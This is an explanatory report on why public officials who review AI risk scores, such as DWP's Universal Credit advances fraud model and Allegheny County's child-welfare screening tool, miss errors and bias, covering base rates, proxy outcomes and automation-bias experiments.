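# Why officials who oversee AI systems miss errors and bias: skill gaps and overtrust in public administration

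## What officials are asked to do when they oversee an AI system

In public administration, human oversight of AI means that a person reviews an AI system's output and has the authority to change or reject it. Governments use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which job seekers get support, which families a child-protection worker investigates and which defendants stay in jail before trial. In most of these settings, a caseworker, clerk or similar public employee without technical training looks at the software's output and makes the final decision. Software that gives a score, a flag or a recommendation while a person formally decides is called a decision-support system.

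The argument for having officials oversee software is that software can process many cases and treat like cases alike, while an official can notice when a particular case is not what it seems. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Whether that is right, and why, depends on what the official has to do with a case.

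### From claim to signature

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require a face-to-face appointment before it paid one. It then opened online applications, and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, put the number of suspected fraudulent requests at 100,000 in about eighteen months. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department responded in part with a machine-learning model, which it has used since 2021.

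The model learned from earlier requests whose outcomes DWP had on file. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record from December 2025, the Universal Credit system sends the claim data for each new request to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. This probability is a risk score, a number that ranks or estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as claim wrongly or reoffend.

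Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a request for review. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes DWP staff reviewing the claimants whose scores exceed it. If the threshold were 0.70, an invented figure, a request scoring 0.69 would go through and one scoring 0.71 would go to an official, although the two scores are nearly the same. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest claimants. These honest claimants are false positives, and every workable threshold produces some.

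The official who receives the request "reviews all available and relevant information", in DWP's words, and approves or declines it. Approval releases the money. After a refusal, the claimant can appeal or ask again, and DWP decides separately on the underlying Universal Credit claim. The Guardian's diagram of the process, *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), shows the result of each review going back into the algorithm, and DWP says the model learns to predict past outcomes. A wrongful refusal can therefore harm more than the one claimant, because unless someone corrects it, it may stay on file as an example of fraud for the next version of the model to learn from.

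A flag can also affect claimants before any official looks at it. DWP used to automatically suspend payments to accounts that its software flagged, but Big Issue, a British magazine, reported in January 2024 that DWP had stopped doing this. Claimants whom the model flags and an official then approves still wait a median of one day longer for their advance than those whom no fraud control picks out.

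Unusually, DWP does not show its reviewers the risk score or tell them that the model sent the case. In many other systems, the person deciding sees the score. DWP also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, partly to find fraud the model missed and partly so that reviewers do not treat every case in the queue as suspect.

An official overrides an AI system when their decision departs from its recommendation, and the override rate is the share of cases in which this happens. At DWP, an official who approves a flagged request overrides the model without knowing it. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that officials had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, for a direct saving of less than £5 million. But DWP withholds the number of requests that the model refers,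 so nobody outside the department can work out what share officials approve.

### Other public uses

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a profiling algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories by age, education, work history and similar data. The category determined how much support a person got, and the person's advisor was allowed to change it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool estimates the likelihood that authorities will remove a child from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Child-welfare staff see this estimate when they decide which reports to investigate. In 2017, New Jersey's courts adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that informs the decision to release or detain a defendant before trial. Its developer stresses that judges need not follow it. COMPAS, another American tool, predicts whether a defendant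 will be arrested again.

In these examples, the official has to decide something slightly different from what the software predicts, so even a perfectly sound prediction would not settle the decision. The Allegheny tool predicts a removal that may happen two years later, while the worker has to decide whether to send someone to the house now. A judge has to weigh a forecast together with everything else that bears on a person's liberty.

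Agencies tend to describe the division of labour between staff and AI only briefly. In October 2026, DWP told an MP that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and said that staff would make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because a review is not yet an investigation, but a claimant could learn little from either about what staff do between opening a case and closing it.

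In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tests oversight by whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". In its worked example, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every score reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button.

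### What the official should catch

Policies seldom spell out which mistakes they expect the reviewer to find. In practice there are four, and they call for very different knowledge.

Wrong input data is the most familiar kind of error. An income figure may appear twice, or an address may be three years out of date. To catch this, the official needs to see the data the system used and compare it with another source, such as a payslip, an identity document or a phone call to the claimant. This takes no understanding of machine learning, and caseworkers were doing it long before they had risk scores.

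The system may also lack information about a circumstance that matters. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, gives the example of undocumented hardship. In such cases the official needs time, contact with the person and a good grasp of the rules. It also helps to know what the score already takes into account. Suppose a claimant has moved house four times in a year, and the official finds this suspicious. If the model already included the moves, an official who adds them to a high score counts them twice.

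An unreliable prediction is harder to catch, because there may be no single wrong entry in the file. The official needs to know how often similar flags have proved correct, and this can vary a great deal between groups of people. DWP published figures for one model in a July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The model was 2.80 times as likely to refer claimants aged 55 to 65 as those aged 35 to 44, but the referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to prove correct. For claimants aged 66 and over, the corresponding figures were 49.24 and 0.23, though this group made up just 0.1% of the data and DWP advises caution. An official who knew this would give less weight to a flag on a 60-year-old than to one on a 40-year-old. DWP's reviewers have no reason to make this adjustment, because they do not know that a model referred the case.

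A system can also treat groups unequally. In the same assessment, non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, while officials refused about the same proportion of the referred requests in each group. In a hypothetical example, if the model referred 100 of every 10,000 UK nationals and 227 of every 10,000 non-UK nationals, and officials refused 30% of referrals from each group, then 70 UK nationals and about 159 non-UK nationals per 10,000 would go through a fraud review and be cleared. Officials need the totals for both groups to see this disparity, because it doesn't show in any one claimant's file.

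A list of the model's inputs would not settle the matter either. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the same model and closed the case without further action. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepted, after seeing classified material, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The gap in referrals can still be real if other inputs differ between UK nationals and everyone else.

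Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because too few of the claimants the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. The department therefore does not know whether the model refers people evenly by race or sex, and its reviewers are unlikely to know either. DWP also counts a referral as correct when an official refuses the payment, so any mistakes officials make affect its measure of how well the model works.

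### Why a check can fail

In an invented example, a 58-year-old claimant asks for an advance after losing her job. The software flags her because an old record still links her bank account to another household. Unlike DWP's software, this software shows its flag to the official, who refuses the request.

An official can fail to correct an error for several reasons. The official may misunderstand the output and take a score of 0.80 as a finding that the claimant has cheated. Another official may understand the score but assume it is right and never open the bank record. A third may be willing to check but unable to see the error, because the screen shows only a name and a flag, without the data behind them. Finally, an official may find the outdated record and know that the woman should get her money, but not be free to act because a manager discourages approving flagged requests or thirty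 more files have to be closed by evening.

When an official follows a wrong flag, the paperwork shows the same refusal and signature whatever the official's reason, so a high rate of agreement between officials and software proves little by itself. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, whose officers frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. It calls this a classic case of automation bias, the habit of following automated advice despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. That may be correct, but officers would also have agreed with the tool frequently if it was usually right, or if they had no time to form their own view.

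*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively. The first is causal power, meaning an available action that changes the outcome; a stop button that does nothing does not count. The second is epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to tell that something is wrong and what would fix it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose that action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive during dull work. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

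These conditions overlap with the four failures but do not match them one to one. An official who cannot interpret a score and one who cannot see the input data both lack epistemic access, but only the first might benefit from training. Overtrust is hard to classify because the official has access to the information but does not check it. The condition about intentions also covers a case missing from the bank record example, in which an official sees the fault and could correct it but is content with the result.

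The remedy depends on the type of failure. Training helps an official who misreads the output. If officials cannot see the fault, they need the relevant data on their screens or, for unequal treatment, an office with the figures has to compile the totals. An official who is not free to act needs a different manager, a lighter caseload or a rule that protects overrides. Several failures can occur in one place. The EDPS reports that Polish job-centre advisors had too little training, too many clients and no clear guidance on overrides, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Training advisors to read the profiles would not have removed the managers' restrictions.

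Remedies can also work against each other. DWP hides the score from its reviewers, which makes it hard for them to defer to the model but also prevents them from asking how reliable it is for the person whose request they are reading.

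## What a risk score can tell an official, and common misreadings

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County see the kind of output that DWP hides from its reviewers. Their screen shows either a number from 1 to 20 or a message that the county's rules decide the case by default, with no explanation of either. To use such a number, an official has to know what the software predicts and how often it has been right. Without that knowledge, officials can easily misread the number in several ways.

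### A score taken as a verdict

A fraud score of 0.80 describes a group of similar claims, though it can sound like a finding about the claimant. If the model's estimates are accurate, about 80 of every 100 claims that look like this one in the recorded data turn out to be wrongful. An official cannot tell from the score whether the claim under review is one of those 80 or one of the other 20. If the estimates are inaccurate, the true number of wrongful claims per 100 might be 50.

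An official can learn even less from a number on a scale. In Allegheny, a score of 20 is the top of the scale, not a probability, and the screen doesn't show how many families with that score later lose a child to care. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the score seemed to be high mainly because the tool had counted the father's records. The screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. The score was a poor guide to this family, though it may have been a fair summary of families with similar records.

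Even when a flag correctly identifies a wrong payment, it does not show that the claimant was dishonest. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives DWP's estimates of what it overpaid in 2025-26: £6.8 billion through suspected fraud, £2.0 billion through claimants' honest mistakes and £1.1 billion through officials' mistakes. Nearly a third of the overpaid money was therefore not linked to suspected fraud.

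### Accuracy taken as the chance that a flag is right

Suppose a vendor advertises its fraud software as 90% accurate, and the software flags a claim. An official might conclude that the claim has a 90% chance of being wrongful, when the real chance could be 14%.

How often a flag is right depends on the base rate, which is how common the predicted thing is among everyone the system scores. For example, if 10,000 claims have a base rate of 2%, 200 are wrongful and 9,800 are rightful. Software that flags 80% of the wrongful claims catches 160 and misses 40. If its false positive rate is 10%, it also flags 10% of the rightful claims, or 980. Officials then have 1,140 flagged claims to review, of which 160, or about 14%, are wrongful.

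The vendor's claim is true. The software gave the right answer on 160 wrongful and 8,820 rightful claims, or 8,980 out of 10,000, which is an accuracy of 89.8%. But software that never flagged anybody would be right on 9,800 claims, an accuracy of 98%. When wrongful claims are rare, accuracy mostly measures how often the software correctly leaves rightful claims unflagged.

If b is the base rate, d the share of wrongful claims that the software flags and f the false positive rate, then

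share of flags that are right = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

With the figures above, this is 0.016 ÷ 0.114, or 0.14. The following table shows the same software (d = 80%, f = 10%) at different base rates.

| Base rate | Wrongful claims flagged, per 10,000 | Rightful claims flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
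| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |

Flags from this software are right more often than wrong only when the base rate is above about 11%. Real base rates vary a lot, even within one department. According to the National Audit Office, DWP overpaid 0.2% of its State Pension spending, 8.5% of Universal Credit and 10% of Pension Credit. These are shares of spending, not claims, so they can't be used as base rates in the formula, but they suggest the same tool might perform very differently if DWP moved it from one benefit to another.

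A flag that is right 14% of the time is still useful, because the claims it picks out are seven times as likely as the average claim to be wrongful. That justifies opening the file but not refusing payment. An official who ignores the flags because six in seven are wrong would let through the 160 wrongful claims, out of 200, that the system flagged.

DWP found its advances model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraudulent requests as a random sample. If 1% of the requests in the sample were fraudulent, a flag would be right 2.9% of the time, and if 10% were, 29% of the time. DWP does not give the percentage of requests that were fraudulent, but it estimates that fraud and error made up between zero and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced in 2024-25, or at most 7.5%. If the fraudulent share of requests is similar to that share of money, the model's flags are right at most about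 22% of the time. This ceiling is rough, partly because the estimate covers only money that got past DWP's checks.

### A proxy taken for the thing itself

Software learns from recorded outcomes, so when nobody records the thing an agency cares about, developers choose a measurable proxy for it. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on machine learning and fairness, gives the examples of arrests as a proxy for crime and sales as a proxy for job performance. If an employer used past performance reviews to predict who will be a good employee, the software would learn the managers' prejudices along with their judgement. More data of the same kind would not help, because the fault is in what the software is built to predict.

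Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department, says its screening tool should help screeners miss fewer conditions that may lead to maltreatment and send fewer investigators to homes where maltreatment is unlikely. But the tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. The two can differ, because some abuse is never discovered and removal depends partly on how closely the agency is already watching the family. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the risk of removal is "inherently going to be increased by our involvement", since only the agency can remove children. The score is a forecast of what the agency will do, and screeners misread it when they treat it as a measure of the child's immediate danger.

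Most of the staff in that study seem to have understood this. They said they based their decisions on immediate safety, and several thought a two-year forecast had little to do with that, though one supervisor worried that screeners might confuse the two. In 2018 a deputy director of the department had attributed the screeners' focus on the immediate allegation to a lack of trust in the score. The designers had chosen the long horizon to complement the screeners' attention to the short term. So an official who gives the score little weight may have read it correctly but disagree with management about which question to ask.

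The recorded outcome can be in dispute. When a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records the overpayment as the claimant's error, even though its own records show the income. The head of the National Audit Office thinks these are official errors and has objected to the practice since 2018-19. DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025-26 by failing to take income from other benefits into account. Software trained on DWP's labels would predict claimant error in cases that the auditor considers official error.

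### A missing input taken as proof of fairness

A 2016 investigation found that in many American cities, Amazon's free same-day delivery reached White residents at more than double the rate for Black residents. Amazon replied that race was not an explicit factor in its system, but *Introduction* notes that the effect was still unequal. Where people live correlates with their race, so a system can sort people by race without any data field for it.

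The same can happen in a benefits office. In an invented example, a fraud model has no field for nationality but gives a higher score to people whose first UK payslip is recent. It will refer many more foreign nationals than British ones, and an official who reads only its list of inputs could miss this.

The IMA relied partly on such an absence when it closed its inquiry into DWP's advances model, though it also considered DWP's fairness assessment and material from other bodies. It concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage, even though the assessment showed a gap in referrals between UK and non-UK nationals. The IMA could still be right, since its remit covers citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring countries, and the gap might mostly affect people from elsewhere. DWP's published figures do not separate the two groups.

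Removing an input shows only that the software does not use it directly. To find out whether the software treats groups alike, someone has to compare its results by group, and there are several competing ways to do this. The comparison also requires information about group membership, which an agency may have left out or never collected. Amnesty International, which Trendall quotes, told MPs that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination".

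Officials who notice a pattern in risk scores can be unsure what causes it. Some Allegheny staff thought the tool gave higher scores to poor families and to families from disadvantaged racial groups, but they could not tell whether it used race and income directly or used other factors correlated with them.

### Past performance taken as a promise

DWP also provides councils with a tool that flags housing benefit claims for review. It weighs personal characteristics such as age and number of children, but does not use machine learning. In a pilot, 64% of the claims it flagged had the wrong award. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that in later use the share was 37% in 2020-21, 34% in 2021-22 and 37% in 2022-23. A council official who knew only the pilot result would have expected about two-thirds of flags to be right, but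 only about a third were. Full reviews still saved taxpayers £2.71 for every pound spent on them in 2021-22.

The Guardian does not explain the drop, but a fall in the base rate could have caused it without any change in the tool. The base rate would have fallen if the pilot happened to include a higher share of troublesome claims than the national caseload. For the invented software in the table, a fall in the base rate from 18% to 7% would reduce the share of correct flags from 64% to about 37%.

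Caseloads also change after a launch, so an official needs to know the date of a performance figure, which holds for the claimants and rules that produced it. Universal Credit spending rose from £65.3 billion to £79.2 billion in one year as new claimants arrived and people moved over from older benefits, and the overpayment rate fell from 9.7% to 8.5%. The advances model's extreme referral rate for claimants aged 66 and over may be a related problem. People of that age can get Universal Credit only through a partner or by moving from tax credits, so the model's training data probably included few of them. DWP plans to retrain the model.

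### What officials have been found to know

Kawakami and colleagues came closest to testing officials' knowledge. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The county publishes the model's inputs and their weights, so the researchers could compare what staff believed about the model with what it did.

Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked, even after using it for years. One screener asked the interviewer which factors it used. Several remembered being trained years earlier to run the tool and view the score, but few recalled being told what went into it. Screeners taught themselves by betting on what a score would be before they ran the tool, or by leaving a relative out of the calculation and running it again to see what changed.

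| What staff tended to believe | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children raise the score | Largely correct |
| More people in the report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but more children lowered it |
| A family's welfare records raise the score | The county removed welfare records from the model in November 2018 |
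| The type of allegation matters little or not at all (some staff knew better) | The county added broad types of allegation in 2018 |

This is a fairly good record for people working from guesses. The last two mistakes concern changes the county made in 2018, so some of what staff believed may have been true of an older version. One screener said that allegations had no effect on the score, then saw a score rise after adding two new ones. However, the study covers thirteen people at one agency, and it checked whether they knew the score's inputs, not whether they knew how often a high score proves right.

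Large surveys reach more people but use weaker measures. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries in March 2025, through a website that pays people to take surveys. When asked about particular AI guidelines, only 8% of UK respondents said they knew the British government's framework for generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text or makes images), which had come out just over a year before. But 9% of American respondents also said they knew it. The framework is unlikely to be better known in America than in Britain, so some respondents were probably claiming to recognise a name.

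In the UK, 65% of respondents said there was not enough guidance on using AI, and about 80% of generative AI users across the sample said it made them more productive. These are opinions about their own situation, and neither figure measures how well anyone reads a risk score. Only 19% of workers in social welfare and housing said they had used decision-support AI, but the definition that Esnaashari and colleagues print refers to "medical decision-making", so a caseworker who handles fraud flags every day could reasonably have answered no.

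Other evidence comes from people describing the skills of their colleagues or staff. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals about AI in UK public services, mostly in local government and special needs education. The interviewees described staff without formal AI training and a policy "buried somewhere". The researchers also found that councils had no shared language for error rates, which rarely came up in their discussions. The interviewees were well placed to observe these problems, but their accounts can be wrong. Two of them said 95% of local staff used AI, apparently misstating a Local Government Association finding that 95% of councils were using or exploring generative AI.

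In a 2024 study, Berman, De Fine Licht and Carlsson interviewed professionals in Sweden who assess how much support job seekers need. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes, reactions were mostly negative, partly because of a lack of transparency and AI literacy. That is consistent with a skill gap, but it is evidence about attitudes. None of this research asked officials to estimate how likely a flag was to be right, given a base rate, so there is least direct evidence here for the most consequential misreading.

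### What employers and vendors withhold

It may be unfair to call these misreadings a lack of skill. The base-rate calculation takes one line of arithmetic, but it needs three numbers, none of which DWP publishes for its advances model. Its transparency record lists "N/A" under required training. Trendall counted 17 fields in which DWP withheld details, on the grounds that they could help fraudsters. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

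Allegheny County deliberately told its screeners little about the model because its designers feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The fear was reasonable, since one staff member, who believed that the allegation type affected the score, spoke of not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" when this would push the score up unfairly. But this happened despite the secrecy. The fear also justifies withholding only information about how inputs affect the score. Telling screeners how often a high score proves right, say one time in seven, would not show them how to change a score.

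The employer may not have the answer either. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* quotes the finding by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". Councils that buy software also depend on the seller. One interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study described them as "sort of at the mercy of vendors", who do not always act promptly on feedback.

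A determined official in Allegheny could have found out quite a lot. Staff could have corrected their beliefs about children, welfare records and allegations by reading the county's own website, though the county, oddly, left them to discover this for themselves. They could also send questions to the people who maintained the tool, but said they rarely got a useful answer. At DWP, an official had almost nothing to look up until the fairness assessment of July 2025, about four years after the model went into use. Even that assessment is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell which requests the model referred.

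The council staff who reviewed housing benefit claims could also have counted how many flagged claims had the wrong award. Suppose an official had reviewed 30 flagged claims and found 11 errors, which is about the national rate. If the pilot's 64% had still held, the official should have found about 19, and a result as low as 11 would come up by chance less than once in 200 tries. One official's count of 30 cases could therefore have shown that the tool was not performing as it had in the pilot.

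But a tally of flagged claims leaves out the wrongful ones that the software missed. To find those, someone has to review a random sample of unflagged claims, as DWP does. Counting hardly works at all in child welfare, because the outcome that the Allegheny tool predicts can take two years to occur, and the screener's decision to send an investigator may help bring it about.

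## Belief in machine neutrality and deference to AI advice

An official who understands what a risk score means may still accept it without checking. A common explanation is that people regard machines as objective, and so follow advice from a computer that they would question from a colleague. That would be a problem for governments, which often adopt risk scores in the hope of avoiding human prejudice. But officials could also defer because checking takes effort, or because a flag from the system seems to make the decision for them. These explanations call for different remedies, and experiments can partly distinguish between them.

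### Why officials might defer to a machine

If a colleague tells an official that a claimant seems dishonest, the official may wonder whether the colleague read the file properly or dislikes people like the claimant. A software score of 0.80 doesn't raise the same doubts, because it is a number, the formula is the same for everyone, and software has no personal dislikes. But an official who assumes the score is neutral has no reason to check whether the software treats groups unequally.

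Believing that a tool is neutral is different from believing that it is accurate, and an official could hold either belief without the other. In experiments on deference, researchers have mostly asked people how accurate they think a tool is or how they feel about AI in general, so there is little direct evidence about belief in neutrality.

Officials could also defer to AI advice to save effort, without any belief about machines. To check a flag, an official has to open the bank record, compare dates and perhaps phone the claimant, while accepting the flag takes one click. An official who wants to get through the queue might accept a colleague's note just as readily.

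An official who refuses a claim after an AI system flags it can also shift responsibility to the system if the refusal turns out to be wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, discuss the concern that an algorithm can become a "moral buffer", which distances people from the harm their decisions do.

If people defer to algorithms mainly because they believe in machines, they should follow an algorithm more often than a human adviser who gives identical advice. If they defer mainly to save effort, it should matter little whether the adviser is a human or an algorithm, but they should defer less when the contrary evidence is already on the screen and more when correcting the machine takes extra work.

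### Missed events and wrong instructions in a flight simulator

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An official makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as refusing a rightful claim because the software flagged it. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a child-welfare screener sees a low score and skims past a worrying allegation. Errors of omission are harder for an agency to notice because nothing happens that anyone would appeal.

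The distinction comes from aviation research. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

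Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent about six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

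Students with the aid did better overall than students without it, because they did better on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly. On the 12 events that it got wrong, they responded correctly to fewer than six on average, while unaided students responded correctly to almost all twelve. Similarly, a benefits agency that bought a decision-support system might become more accurate overall while making more mistakes on the claimants whom the system got wrong.

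The students guessed on average that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so overestimating it does not explain why they followed it. Still, students who said that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them offload responsibility, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been describing how they had behaved. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports the researchers' proposed causes, including a preference for mental shortcuts, a tendency to slack off when sharing a task, and a habit of treating computers as authority figures.

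Skitka tested some of these ideas in later studies. Pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, even though having someone else watching might discourage slacking off. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid did not help either. Students taught about both kinds of error followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed as many events the aid did not report as the other students did, perhaps because it is easier to question an instruction than to keep watching for something nobody has mentioned.

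In another study, Skitka tested whether people see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while its gauges showed the other engine failing. Over 18 rounds, Skitka varied the stated reliability of each source and asked which engine they would shut down. The students usually went with the more reliable source. On average they did not favour the computer, though some leaned towards it and others towards the gauges. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, since students who had both readings in front of them weighed them sensibly.

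Professionals made the same mistake as these students. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight on which an automated system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. So people's statements about how they would use a machine's advice are weak evidence of how they will act at work.

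### Effort and attitudes in a test with 2,784 people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a much larger experiment as evidence that automation bias persists with AI. According to its summary, participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The original study reports both findings, but the extra effort did less harm than the summary implies.

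For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the US through a website that pays for small tasks. Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by AI, was correct. The researchers had supplied these figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

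Having to type in the right figure made participants reject fewer of the AI's suggestions. They missed more of its errors but also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake. These effects roughly cancelled out, as accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. An agency that requires a written reason for every override should therefore expect fewer overrides. Whether its decisions get worse depends on how many of the overrides it loses would have been correct.

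The researchers measured attitudes with a survey that 1,230 of the participants had completed a week earlier. People who viewed AI more favourably overlooked more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This is the experiment's closest test of whether belief causes deference, but researchers cannot randomly assign attitudes, and sceptics may differ in other ways, such as knowing more about the subject. The survey also asked about AI and automation in general, not about whether machines are impartial.

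The kind of error mattered far more than the extra step. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference, which suggests that many participants were already trying but did not know enough. Accepting a wrong figure for lack of knowledge is not a sign of faith in machines. Officials probably know the rules of the benefit they administer better than these participants knew emissions accounting.

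The experiment also cannot show that the AI label made anyone more trusting, because every suggestion carried that label and no group worked without suggestions. To isolate the effect of belief in machines, researchers have to give people the same advice and change only its apparent source.

### Algorithms and human experts in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested deference to AI advice in three survey experiments. Participants decided whether to renew teachers' employment contracts. They saw a numerical prediction of a teacher's performance, which the researchers described as 95% accurate, and a human resources evaluation that contradicted it. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

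| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dutch public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | Dutch public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Neither of the first two studies found a significant difference between the algorithm and the expert. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the expert (4.8% versus 8.6%, an odds ratio of 0.54). If the two groups were the same size, about 32 civil servants followed the algorithm and 58 followed the expert.

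The second study also varied the teacher's name. Participants acted on a low score 12.3% of the time when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name and 8.6% of the time when the teacher had a Dutch name. This is an example of selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it fits one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes.

If seeing algorithms as impartial gave people an excuse to act on a prejudice, the gap between the names should be wider when the low score came from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between the two gaps, although an experiment needs many more participants to compare two gaps than to detect one.

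These are the best-designed tests of whether officials trust machines more than people, and they count against the idea. They do not show that officials review AI output well, partly because they compared advice from algorithms with advice from human experts. If people trusted both equally and far too much, the two percentages would still match. The comparison suits an agency that is replacing an expert's opinion with software. But many agencies give a score to staff who used to decide alone, and for them the useful comparison would be with officials who see no score.

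How participants received the contrary evidence matters even more. They had the evaluation in front of them, like Skitka's students who read the computer's report and the gauges side by side and showed no bias. In the earlier invented case of the 58-year-old woman, an official would see only the flag on her claim and would have to go and find the outdated bank record. If people defer mainly because they fail to look, an experiment that gives them the contrary evidence removes most of the problem. Participants also had no queue of other cases and no manager counting how many they closed.

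The participants who followed the score may not have been wrong, because anyone who took "95% accurate" at face value had some reason to put the score ahead of the evaluation. The percentages measure how often people followed the score, not how often they made a mistake. Surprisingly few followed it, given a precise number and such a high claimed accuracy. A numerical score does not automatically outweigh a written assessment when people have both.

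For the same reason, the third study is only partial evidence of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice because it comes from a machine, even when following it would give better results. The source of the advice clearly influenced the civil servants, but nobody knows whether following the algorithm would have improved their decisions. When people do reject good advice, the harm can be enormous. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected their computer system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

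The third study's result is also hard to interpret because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed the civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. Between the second study and the third, the share of participants who followed the expert barely changed, from 9.5% to 8.6%, while the share who followed the algorithm fell by more than half. The gap between Moroccan-Dutch and Dutch names did not reappear. One would expect both changes from people who had just read about a discriminatory algorithm and who may have guessed what the survey was about.

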